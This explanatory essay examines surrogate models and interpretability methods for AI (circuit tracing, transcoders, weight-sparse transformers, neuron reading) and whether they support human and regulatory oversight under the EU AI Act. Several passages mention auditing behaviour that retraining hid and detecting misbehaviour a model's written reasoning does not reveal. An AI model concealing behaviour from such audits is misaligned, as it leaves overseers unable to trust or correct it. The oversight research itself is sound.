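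An auditor can use a surrogate with high measured fidelity to predict the target's usual answers, suggest which inputs matter, and pick out cases to query. The surrogate alone can't establish why the target rejected a particular person or rule out rare failures. Rudin suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, which fits this use well.

A surrogate also can't show people how to change their real outcomes. Páez suggests that patients could use the diabetes tree to plan changes such as smoking less, though he acknowledges that surrogates do not supply causal information. A faithful tree could show which changes would lower the *predicted* risk, but showing which would prevent diabetes requires medical evidence.

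### Where small models fall short

Rudin's claim that simple models are often as accurate as complex ones applies mainly to tables whose columns already have useful meanings, such as age or the number of previous offences. Choosing those columns may have been much of the work. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) gives the example of a decision tree learning the boundary y = x. If x and y are whole numbers from 1 to 100 and the right answer is yes whenever y is at least x, an ordinary tree needs 199 leaves to be right every time. If someone adds a column for y − x, the tree only has to ask whether that value is at least 0.

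Nobody has a similarly short list of useful columns for photographs or speech. A tree that split on the brightness of individual pixels would be inaccurate and hard to interpret. Menzies and colleagues exclude such tasks and text generation from their claims.

Rudin argues that image models can still be partly readable. She describes a neural network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of training images, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. These comparisons determine the network's answer, so they are not a surrogate. Such networks have been about as accurate as the ones they were based on, but they are not small. A reader can see which parts the network matched, but not how it calculated that they were similar.

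Even on tables, small models sometimes lose, as EZR did on some of Rayegan and Menzies's 60 tuning tasks. But none of EZR's competitors there was a *tabular foundation model*, a large neural network already trained on many tables to predict missing outcomes in a new table from its labelled rows. Menzies and colleagues acknowledge that transformer-based predictors might change their results. The evidence here therefore doesn't establish how far small trees trail the best tabular models in 2026. A fair test would give a foundation model and a tree-learning program the same labelled rows and compare their accuracy on new ones.

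## Can surrogates make large language models inspectable?

A decision tree can imitate a credit model because both use the same named inputs, such as income and savings. Free text has no such inputs. A tree could test whether the fifth word of a film review is "good", but adding "Well," to the start would shift every word by one position and might change the tree's output. Testing whether "good" appears anywhere avoids this problem, but the tree then treats "good" and "not good" alike unless it also checks for "not". Negation works much like parity, because one more "not" reverses the meaning, and each extra word that does this can double the number of leaves. The tree's output is also too limited, because each leaf holds one answer, while a language model can write an enormous number of different replies.

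Researchers have therefore tried other stand-ins for language models. Some study an open model in place of a closed one, some build a more readable copy of a model's internals, and some fit a few rules to a model's behaviour on one narrow task.

### An open model in place of a closed one

Most tools for studying the inside of a language model need its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what it does. Companies keep the weights of many leading models secret, so outside researchers often study a model whose weights anyone can download and hope that their findings also apply to the secret models. This substitute is not small, and it is not trained to imitate the model it stands in for.

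In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested at Meta whether an open model can be used to inspect a closed one. They distinguish four levels of fidelity. *Prediction fidelity* is how closely the two models agree on the log-odds of an answer. *Attribution fidelity* is how closely they agree on which parts of the input matter. *Mechanistic fidelity* is how closely their internals match, and *cross-level fidelity* is how well the open model's internals predict the closed model's attributions.

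They calculated attributions by removing one part of the prompt at a time and recording how much the log-odds changed. Suppose two models read a three-sentence passage and both answer yes with log-odds of 2.0, a probability of 88%.

| Log-odds of "yes" | Full passage | Without sentence 1 | Without sentence 2 | Without sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Model B | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 0.4 |

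Sentence 2 has an attribution of 1.5 in model A and 0.2 in model B. The models give the same answer with the same confidence but rely on different sentences.

Chlenski and colleagues compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. They measured agreement by r², the square of the correlation, which is more lenient than the R² used earlier for surrogates because it ignores differences of scale. If one model's log-odds were always twice the other's, r² would be 1.

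The median r² between pairs of models was 0.72 for predictions but 0.45 for attributions. When the researchers removed single words instead of whole sentences, agreement on attributions fell to 0.17. Random variation explains little of the sentence-level gap, since repeated measurements agreed with each other at 0.91 or higher.

Even the agreement on predictions is less impressive than it looks, because two models' predictions will correlate if both models tend to get the answer right. Suppose each model's log-odds average +3 when the true answer is yes and −3 when it is no, with a standard deviation of 2 around each average. If the two models' variations around these averages are unrelated, r² is 0 within each group of questions. But if the groups are the same size, r² over all the questions is (9/13)² = 0.48. The table shows the results when Chlenski and colleagues separated the BoolQ questions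 by true answer.

| Questions included | Predictions (median r²) | Attributions (median r²) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| True answer is yes | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| True answer is no | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Yes, and both models right | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| No, and both models right | 0.20 | 0.51 |

Agreement on attributions barely changes across the first three rows, because subtracting one log-odds from another removes the difference between "yes" and "no" questions. The last two rows need more caution, because selecting questions that both models answered correctly also narrows the range of log-odds.

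The results for attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier word, suggest caution about relying on the open model's internals. Average attention patterns agreed very closely between open models (median r² of 0.90) but predicted almost nothing about attributions in another model (median r² of 0.002). Two models can therefore attend to the same words and still use them differently. The best predictor among the internal signals tested on BoolQ reached only 0.26.

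The open model therefore has a rather limited role. An auditor who can query the closed model can measure attributions directly by removing sentences from its prompts. She would need the open model only to study mechanisms, and the evidence that mechanisms carry over to the closed model is weak.

An open model can still help on some prompts. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to guess which sentence in a prompt most influenced GPT-4o's answer. On the third of prompts where a single sentence most strongly supported the answer, Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple word-matching rule. On the other prompts, it was right 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer didn't help identify the prompts on which its guesses were reliable.

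All of these tests involved classification, and the models are now old. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6. The Claude and GPT-5 families were left out because their interfaces don't return the probabilities the method requires, so an auditor couldn't use the method on them.

### Replacement models

Researchers who have the weights can build a more readable copy of the model itself. In a transformer, attention layers move information between words, and *multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers* process the information at each word. An MLP layer consists of neurons, each of which produces one number. Many researchers came to think neurons were a poor unit to study because a single neuron often responds to several apparently unrelated things.

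In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, replaced the neurons with a much larger set of *features*, which are meant to correspond to recognisable concepts. One feature, for example, makes the model more likely to produce a number ending in 5.

The features come from a *cross-layer transcoder*, a second network that takes the input to each MLP layer and learns to reproduce the output of that layer and all later ones. Training minimises the error in those outputs plus a penalty for using many features at once. This is the same kind of trade-off as L + λR for an ordinary surrogate, except that the penalty limits how many features are active at a time, not how many exist. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, but only about a hundred are typically active on each *token*, a word or piece of a word.

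Replacing the output of every MLP layer with the transcoder's output produces a *replacement model*. For a small research model with 18 layers, the best replacement matched the original's most likely next token on 50% of prompts. The prompts were varied and harder than average, because the researchers kept only those that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. Errors also accumulate in the replacement model, because an error in an early layer changes the input to every later layer.

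To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a *local replacement model*, which keeps the original's attention patterns for that prompt and adds back the transcoder's errors. If a layer's true output is 10 and the transcoder gives 7, the local model adds a constant 3. This correction guarantees that its output matches the original's on that prompt, so the match is not evidence of fidelity. If a researcher then changes the input so that the true output rises to 14 but the transcoder's rises only to 8, the local model still adds 3 and gives 11 instead of 14.

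The main test is therefore whether the two models respond alike to changes. One layer after a change, its effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. In a separate test, one feature's influence on another in the local model had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the first feature in the original model.

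The copy can also miss the part of the computation that a reviewer most wants to see. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked what year the Second World War ended and correctly chose option B, the explanation traced the answer to a feature for text following "(B)". It didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because that step depended on attention, which the method takes as given. In another example, the model refused a request for malicious software disguised with scrambled spelling, the kind of request a safety reviewer would want to understand. Almost everything the graph contained for the scrambled words was unexplained error. Friedman and colleagues' simplified transformers also diverged from the originals on unfamiliar inputs.

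Later figures depend heavily on the prompts. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a replacement for a model with 600 million parameters had the same most likely next token as the original 98.7% of the time, though the prompts were a narrow set about agents' memory. For varied text, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still reports a match only about 50% of the time.

Matching the original more closely wouldn't show that the copy works in the same way. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a case where the original reaches an answer in two steps and a transcoder reproduces it perfectly in one. The penalty for active features encourages this, because computing the answer in one step uses fewer features. A reviewer would see a shorter explanation with perfect fidelity, but it would be wrong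 about how the original works.

### Weight-sparse transformers and bridges

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried training transformers to be readable from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they forced nearly all of each model's weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

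The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they searched for the smallest *circuit*, a set of connected parts that could do the task with everything else frozen at its average value. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary "dense" models that predicted code equally well.

One circuit determines whether quoted text closes with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects the opening mark, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. An attention unit then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. The complete circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections.

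Another circuit, which detects whether a list contains another list, revealed a fault. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list would dilute the average. The model did fail on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. Studying the readable model had therefore helped the researchers find a weakness in other models.

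However, a weight-sparse transformer with no link to an existing dense model is a directly learned model, not a surrogate. Gao and colleagues made this link by training a sparse model together with *bridges* to an existing dense one. At each layer, one part of the bridge translates the dense model's internal activity into the sparse model's, and another part translates it back. During training, they also ran hybrids that switch from one model to the other partway through, and penalised differences between the hybrids' predictions and the dense model's.

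The researchers then gave the dense model text that opened with a double quotation mark. In the sparse model, they changed the signal for the type of mark from double to single, and they used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the text with a single mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Both models had only four layers and the researchers chose the signals by hand, so these two successes don't establish how often a bridged copy would be right.

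Another obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to explain a leading model in full. They suggest training a bridged copy for a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception.

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a replication from Anthropic's fellowship programme, casts doubt on the circuits themselves. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with a weaker result on the third. But the search for small circuits could also find them for tasks the model had never learned. One nonsense task required "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A circuit of about 30 parts did this with over 95% accuracy, while the real task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10.

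In a second test, the model had to choose a pronoun for the first of two people named in a sentence. The search used only sentences that paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed by using either name. Many of the circuits used the wrong name and failed almost completely when both people had the same gender, while the original model was right on 81% of those sentences. These experiments set the unused parts to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used average values, which may give more faithful circuits. In the replication, using averages also raised the number of parts in the circuit for the simple pronoun task to about 100.

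### Can people read the neurons directly?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers may not need a copy. Cammarata attributed the famous examples of neurons that mixed unrelated concepts to badly designed older networks, weak tools and misread evidence. For instance, a neuron that responded to "iy" came to respond to "diy" during training, and then to "do it yourself". The last phrase doesn't contain "iy", but the connection makes sense to anyone who knows how the neuron developed.

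Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately and estimates that about 90% of them have one main job in Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Cammarata warns that this figure depends on how weak a response can be and still count, and on what qualifies as a single job.

Goodfire followed this with a more systematic study of another Qwen model. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron outputs they studied raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. A second model used the descriptions to judge whether a neuron would respond to a passage, and was right 95% of the time. However, this was an easy test because the comparison passages were random. A description may be enough to tell a passage about Colorado from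 a random one, but not from one about Utah.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, reached similar conclusions by looking at what neurons add to a model's output. In one example, a neuron makes the same contribution, promoting the word "John", in two unrelated contexts, when the text refers to a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and when it refers to the author of the fourth Gospel. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

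In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that many transcoder features were near-copies of single neurons. In the later layers of several models, these features accounted for around half or more of all feature activity. Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoders made better replacement models than neurons did. Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same when they kept only the strongest neurons, but the result reversed after they trained a small correction to the neurons' combined output. The corrected neurons preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, even though they reproduced each layer's output less accurately, so some of what a transcoder captures evidently has little effect on the model's behaviour.

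Transcoders still outperformed neurons on very specific concepts. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase in about 76% of cases, while the best neuron did so in almost none. A reviewer looking for a rare, specific trigger might therefore want a transcoder.

The strongest objection to reading neurons directly is that there are too many of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied Goodfire's limit of 2.9% extra error to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A person who spent five seconds on each neuron's description would need almost 400 hours to explain one token of the largest model's output. The method only sets the other neurons to zero,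 so a trained correction might reduce the number needed.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a different concern, which is that the results depend on the prompts. One purpose of this research is to explain surprising and harmful behaviour, and a neuron that looks simple on ordinary text may not look simple there.

The studies make a good case that individual neurons are more readable than most researchers thought in 2023. They don't show that a person can follow what thousands of neurons do together, but a reviewer with a specific question may not have to. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of a retrained model with those of the original, and the differences helped an auditor find behaviour that the retraining had hidden. Neurons usually did worse at detecting harmful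 text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### A few rules for one narrow task

A short surrogate is possible when a language model can give only a few answers. Ozaki and colleagues could extract trees from language models because the sentences they used had a few fixed slots. *J-Miner* (2026) handles freer text by fitting compact rules to language models that were further trained as classifiers, for example to detect toxic or sarcastic messages.

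The rules' variables come from the classifier's internal activity rather than directly from the words in the message. On the data used to build them, the rules reached 90% fidelity with one variable on text messages, two on toxicity and three on formality. These scores are hard to judge without knowing how common each label was.

When the researchers froze the rules and applied them in a new setting, fidelity fell from 84.3% to 80.5% for sentiment and from 90.5% to 84.7% for toxicity. Rules based on the surface of the text reached only 62.3% and 61.0% in that setting. The internal variables therefore seem to carry information about the classifier that its input words alone do not.

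A further experiment separated the effect of choosing the variables from the effect of fitting the rules. The researchers kept the variables they had selected by imitating the classifier, but refitted the weights to the true labels. The resulting rules still agreed with the classifier on 88.7% of cases and repeated 63.7% of its errors. So much shared error in rules fitted to the true labels suggests that the choice of variables itself reproduces some of the classifier's mistakes. A reviewer who relied on these rules would still miss more than a third of the classifier's errors.

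A rule with three variables is short, but each variable summarises a large calculation. Readers must first learn what each one means, and Lage and colleagues found that new concepts slow readers down. Someone without access to the classifier's weights couldn't calculate the variables.

*Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026) avoids this difficulty by using a task whose inputs already have names. A language model supervises an automated system, identifies what has gone wrong and selects a way to recover. A decision tree gradually learns to take over this work. It uses the same measurements and thresholds as the language model's instructions, and people can print and audit it.

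The tree starts with short rules and adds a question only when the language model's output contradicts one. Suppose a rule is to pause whenever the motor is hot, but the language model outputs "continue" when the motor is hot and the load is light. The tree then adds a question about load. The tree acts on a rule only after the language model has confirmed it in more than one episode. A rule that is repeatedly contradicted goes back to the language model.

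Two confirmations are a weak test of a rule. If the rule gives a different answer from the language model in 10% of cases, it still has an 81% chance of passing two independent checks (0.9²). But wherever the tree makes the decision instead of the language model, the auditor is reading the actual decision rule.

### How much would a person have to read?

The table compares the sizes of these stand-ins. A *node* is one part of a circuit or graph, such as a feature or a neuron.

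| Stand-in | Size | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Open model (Qwen 2.5-14B) | 14 billion weights | Any text |
| Strongest neurons in the largest Gemma 3 | About 286,000 neurons | One token |
| Circuit-tracing graph, after pruning | Often hundreds of nodes | One token |
| Weight-sparse circuit for quotation marks | 12 nodes, 9 connections | One coding task |
| J-Miner rule at 90% fidelity | 1 to 3 variables on some tasks | One classification task |

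The only surrogates that a person could read in a few minutes each cover one narrow task. Shrinking a larger explanation also removes some of its content. Ameisen and colleagues' graph for one prompt about an acronym had 236 nodes and a completeness score of 0.87. This score measures how much of the influence on the graph's nodes comes from identified features rather than errors or removed parts. Cutting the graph to 55 nodes reduced the score to 0.70, and cutting it to 27 reduced it to 0.58.

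Many small explanations don't easily add up to an explanation of the whole model. Gao and colleagues spent about one researcher-day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand, and they had chosen circuits that looked simple. At that rate, a thousand behaviours would take one person about four years of work. Another language model could do much of this work, as one did when it audited the stroke models, but people would have to check its reports.

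Two leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain models completely. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate safety problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to break models down completely into readable components. That team now concentrates more on detecting misbehaviour that a model's written reasoning doesn't reveal and on finding the causes of particular incidents.

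## Can formal oversight rely on a surrogate?

A company required to show that people can oversee its AI system might offer a regulator a surrogate as evidence. The regulator then has to decide how much this small, readable imitation proves about the original model, which nobody has fully inspected.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The systems must also come with instructions that contain "concise, complete, correct and clear information".

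Neither article applies yet. Under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act in July 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, including remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The rules were delayed partly because technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, and it concerns quality management. The standards that might settle whether a surrogate is good enough are still unfinished.

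Article 14 doesn't mention surrogates. It lists five things that the people overseeing a system must be able to do, and a surrogate could help with at most two.

| What people must be able to do | Could a surrogate help? |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice anomalies | Partly, since it shows usual behaviour but may miss rare failures |
| Stay aware of automation bias | No, and a readable formula can distract people from errors |
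| Interpret the output correctly, using the tools available | Yes, if it follows the system closely on similar cases |
| Disregard or reverse the output | No, because this takes authority and time |
| Interrupt the system | No |

Article 13 is also hard to satisfy with a surrogate alone. A tree with five questions is concise and clear, but it leaves things out and is sometimes wrong about the target. Adding a list of the cases where the tree and the target differ would make the information more complete and correct, but also longer.

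Article 14 does not require developers to test whether reviewers catch errors. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) also criticise the Act for focusing on the companies that provide AI systems, which they argue does not adequately address automation bias caused by a system's design or the setting in which people use it. For example, even if a provider supplied a carefully built surrogate with its fidelity clearly marked, a benefits office could give each case worker only two minutes to look at it.

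The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Britain's ICO, which recommends surrogates, wrote in its guidance on this rule that a decision doesn't escape the restriction just because a person has "rubber-stamped" it. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, quotes this warning and argues that even much more serious review usually fails.

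### Green's case against relying on human review

Green examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other official papers that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. Green found that these policies rarely cite evidence that people can do the job.

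Much of the evidence suggests people can't oversee automated systems effectively. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it, so people still follow a system's advice, or assume nothing is wrong when it gives no warning, without checking enough. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. People also reject good advice. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

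Explanations don't reliably improve human oversight. Green cites studies in which explanations increased people's trust in wrong recommendations, and one in which this happened even though the explanations had no basis in how the algorithm worked. If that result holds for surrogates, an unfaithful surrogate could reassure a reviewer as much as a faithful one.

Green also cites the apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues as evidence that transparency makes people worse at correcting errors. But the effect disappeared when people made their own estimates before seeing the model's. Green considers this kind of prompting a promising way to improve oversight, and says how far such improvements can go is an open empirical question. He also mentions an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

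Green's second criticism is that requiring human review can make a faulty system look safe. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS scores as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use a score that never changes a sentence. If the score does change sentences, the court needed to ask whether it was good enough, since requiring judges to use their own discretion doesn't show that it is.

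Human review can also shift blame onto the reviewers. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the software's vendors and the police chief blamed the officers who handled the case. Green argues that the people who chose the system were more responsible, especially since the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. A surrogate could make this worse, because an agency that had given its officers a readable summary of the system could more easily claim that they should have caught its mistakes.

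Green would replace this reliance on individual reviewers with a decision by the institution, in two stages:

1. Before an agency uses an algorithm, it justifies the choice in writing. It has to show that the use is acceptable at all, that the algorithm is reliable enough for the stakes, and that the decision doesn't depend too heavily on individual judgement. If people are to oversee the algorithm, the agency tests them with it, first using members of the public in a laboratory and then the officials who will do the work.
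2. The agency publishes its justification, and the public or an elected body approves or rejects it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar rule for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use without the council's approval.

A surrogate could be useful evidence in the first stage, where analysts have weeks to study a model instead of minutes to judge a case. Green's evidence is also much less relevant to this work, because he defines human oversight as judgement made when an algorithm makes a particular prediction. But he also wants the algorithm's source code, training data and development process to be open, and a surrogate can't replace those.

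Under Green's proposal, people would still need to understand complex models. A city council would depend on the agency's report just as a judge depends on a score, and its members may know less about the subject. The advantage is that the council can refuse the whole system, while a judge can only reject one recommendation at a time.

*Streamlining Software Reviews* draws a different lesson from Green, that reviewers should see only a few informative examples. It adds that a system is simpler to audit when the reviewer can go through every example behind the model. A panel could read all the examples behind an EZR tree grown from 50 labelled rows, but not those behind a surrogate fitted to thousands of a network's answers. Even for the EZR tree, a shorter review wouldn't settle whether an agency should be using the model at all.

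### When should a regulator demand a simple model?

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, use economic theory to compare two policies. A regulator can allow only simple models, which it can read completely, or it can allow complex models and check each one through a simple summary, a linear surrogate that uses only a few of the model's inputs.

Under the second policy, the regulator chooses the surrogate's inputs and their weights. The lender, hospital or employer then builds the most accurate model it can, provided that the model's surrogate has those weights. The regulator therefore controls the part of the model that the surrogate captures and leaves the rest to the organization.

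One of the paper's examples concerns a company and its hiring manager, with the company in the regulator's role. Suppose half of the applicants have a degree and 30% have a gap in their work history, and gaps are equally common among people with and without degrees. The manager wants the best prediction of job performance, which is

score = 46 + 20 × degree − 20 × gap

where each input is 1 if the applicant has it and 0 otherwise. Gaps are more common among women, and the company is willing to lose some accuracy to bring men's and women's scores closer together. It would prefer

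score = 41.5 + 20 × degree − 5 × gap

Both formulas give an average score of 50. The table shows the average squared difference between the resulting scores and the company's preferred scores under each rule.

| Company's rule | Manager's resulting formula | Average squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 46 + 20 × degree − 20 × gap | 47.25 |
| Use degrees only | 40 + 20 × degree | 5.25 |
| Any model, with a check on degrees | 46 + 20 × degree − 20 × gap | 47.25 |
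| Any model, with a check on gaps | 41.5 + 20 × degree − 5 × gap | 0 |

The check on degrees achieves nothing, because the manager and the company already agree about degrees. But a tool designed to summarise the manager's model as fully as possible would choose degrees, because they account for 54% of the variation in the manager's scores, while gaps account for 46%. In this example, the surrogate with the lower fidelity prevents the harm.

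This is why Blattner and colleagues recommend *targeted* surrogates over general ones. A general surrogate uses the inputs that best describe the model's average behaviour. A targeted one uses the inputs that best describe the difference between what the company wants and what the regulator wants. If the regulator is worried about unequal treatment of two groups, the targeted surrogate uses the inputs that best predict which group a person belongs to.

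The example also shows when to demand a simple model. Let f be the model the company would choose freely and p the one the regulator would choose. The regulator should allow complex models, with a check, if

U(f − p) < U(p)

On the left, U is the average squared part of the disagreement that the surrogate's inputs can't explain. On the right, U is the average squared part of the regulator's ideal model that a simple model's inputs can't explain. If both use only degrees, the left side is 47.25 and the right side is 5.25, so the simple model is better. Adding a check on gaps reduces the left side to zero, which makes the complex model better.

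If the company's preferred weight for gaps were −15 instead of −5, the two sides would swap to 5.25 and 47.25, and a rule that allowed only degrees would do more harm than no rule. A regulator should therefore require a simple model when the disagreement is serious and hard to identify precisely, and when its own ideal model is nearly simple.

Some disagreements arise without either policy. Suppose a software vendor and a hospital agree on the risk for each kind of patient, but the hospital's patients are older than the vendor's. With enough data, a flexible model can estimate the risk correctly for each kind of patient and so suit both. A simple model has to average over different kinds of patients, and the best average for the vendor may be wrong for the hospital.

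Blattner and colleagues tested their theory on about 300,000 American credit files. The complex models were boosted trees with 518 inputs, and the simple models and surrogates each used five. Lenders approved anyone whose predicted chance of repayment was at least 85%. The table shows how much higher approval rates and predicted repayment were for non-minority applicants than for applicants from ethnic and racial minorities. A smaller squared error means more accurate predictions.

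| Model | Gap in approvals (points) | Gap in predicted repayment (points) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, no check | 4.55 | 10.1 | 0.0934 |
| Complex, general surrogate | 0.87 | 4.6 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted surrogate | 0.04 | 4.0 | 0.1031 |
| Simple, lender's choice | 1.79 | 6.2 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, regulator's choice | 1.00 | 3.5 | 0.1142 |

Complex models checked with a surrogate were more accurate than simple models and had smaller gaps in approvals. The advantage of the targeted surrogate over the general one was less clear. The targeted surrogate almost closed the approval gap, but that result depends on the 85% cut-off, and the gap in predicted repayment was only 0.6 points smaller than with the general surrogate. The researchers also had to infer each person's race and ethnicity from their name and address.

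In a second test, the regulator cared only about how well the model would predict in a recession. The targeted surrogate was barely better than the general one, with a squared error of 0.1555 against 0.1564. Blattner and colleagues write that both sides prefer a complex model with a check to any of the simple models, but their figures for this test don't fully support that. The lender gives the recession a weight of 20%, so its average error is 0.131 with the targeted check and 0.123 with a simple model of its own choosing. Such a lender would prefer the simple model, which means a regulator can't assume lenders will welcome the check.

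The theory also assumes that the regulator knows which harm it wants to detect and has as much information about the applicants as the lender does. A surrogate aimed at racial gaps may reveal nothing about how a model treats disabled applicants. A regulator with several concerns would need several surrogates, and it would still need other kinds of tests for harms nobody has thought of.

### A good test result doesn't last

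Scientists face a similar question when they use models to choose experiments. In chemistry, for example, a surrogate predicts the result of an expensive experiment instead of imitating another model. A program can use it to score thousands of candidate materials and send only the highest-scoring ones to the laboratory. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026) examines when researchers can trust those choices.

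A surrogate can provably have an R² close to 1 and still choose the worst candidate. For example, it might score 9,999 candidates correctly but give the worst one the highest score. That single error hardly affects R², which averages over all the candidates, but a search for the highest score will select that candidate.

Random testing can easily miss such errors. Suppose a surrogate greatly overrates one candidate in 1,000. A test on 100 random candidates has only about a 10% chance of including one of these. A search through 1,000 has a 63% chance, and if it does include one, it will probably select it because its score is so high. Ma and Zhao therefore recommend testing the surrogate the way people will use it, by repeatedly letting it choose from a fresh pool and checking its choices with real experiments. Across 432 surrogates, the results of such tests had rank correlations of 0.80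 to 0.94 with search performance when each test had 120 rounds. The correlation for R² was as low as 0.33.

Ma and Zhao conclude that trust in a surrogate applies only to a particular combination of model, task and deployment. That trust lapses when someone retrains the model or the candidates change. The surrogate's own predictions cannot restore it, because checking a model against its own predictions tends to confirm its mistakes.

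Their paper is about scientific design, so applying this conclusion to oversight is an inference. Unlike a designer, a reviewer who can query the target can check a surrogate's answer without an expensive experiment, and she usually isn't looking for the highest score. But she does use the surrogate to decide which cases to examine, so its errors on those cases matter more to her than its average fidelity.

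The point about retraining applies even more strongly to oversight, because either model can change. Suppose a surrogate agrees with a bank's yes/no loan model on 95% of applicants. The bank then retrains the model, and the new version agrees with the old one on 90%. The surrogate could now agree with the new version on anywhere from 85% to 95% of applicants, and only a new test can show the actual figure. The bank might not think to run one, since the new version could be exactly as accurate as the old.

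Fidelity can also fall when neither model changes. If a surrogate agrees with its target on 98% of salaried applicants and 70% of self-employed ones, its overall fidelity is 96.6% when 5% of applicants are self-employed. If that share rises to 30%, fidelity drops to 89.6%. A reviewer should therefore ask for a new test after every retraining and whenever the mix of cases changes noticeably.

### What a reviewer should be told

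A reviewer needs more than a surrogate's rules and a single fidelity score to judge it. The table lists the other information she needs, with examples of what a lender might supply.

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To check whether the model approves fewer women than men |
| Inputs tested | 5,000 applications from January to June 2026 and 1,000 invented ones, none of them used to fit the surrogate |
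| Fidelity by group | 95% for men and 88% for women, with three-quarters of the errors about women being wrong rejections |
| Worst disagreements found | The 20 largest, including an applicant with a 90% chance of repayment according to the target and 35% according to the surrogate |
| Versions and dates | Version 4.2 of the target, surrogate fitted on 3 July 2026, new test due after any retraining |
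| Who built it | The lender's own risk team |

The purpose comes first because a surrogate that is good for one question may be useless for another, as in the hiring example. The inputs tested show which cases the fidelity score covers. If the lender tested no self-employed applicants, the reviewer has no basis for using the surrogate on them.

In the table's example, most of the surrogate's errors about women are wrong rejections, so it makes the target look harsher towards women than it is. A reviewer who relied on it might accuse the lender unfairly. The reviewer should calculate the approval rates from the target's own answers.

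The list of worst disagreements may miss the largest one, but the reviewer can still use it to look for a pattern. If 15 of the 20 cases involve people who recently moved house, she knows which applicants to send to the target next.

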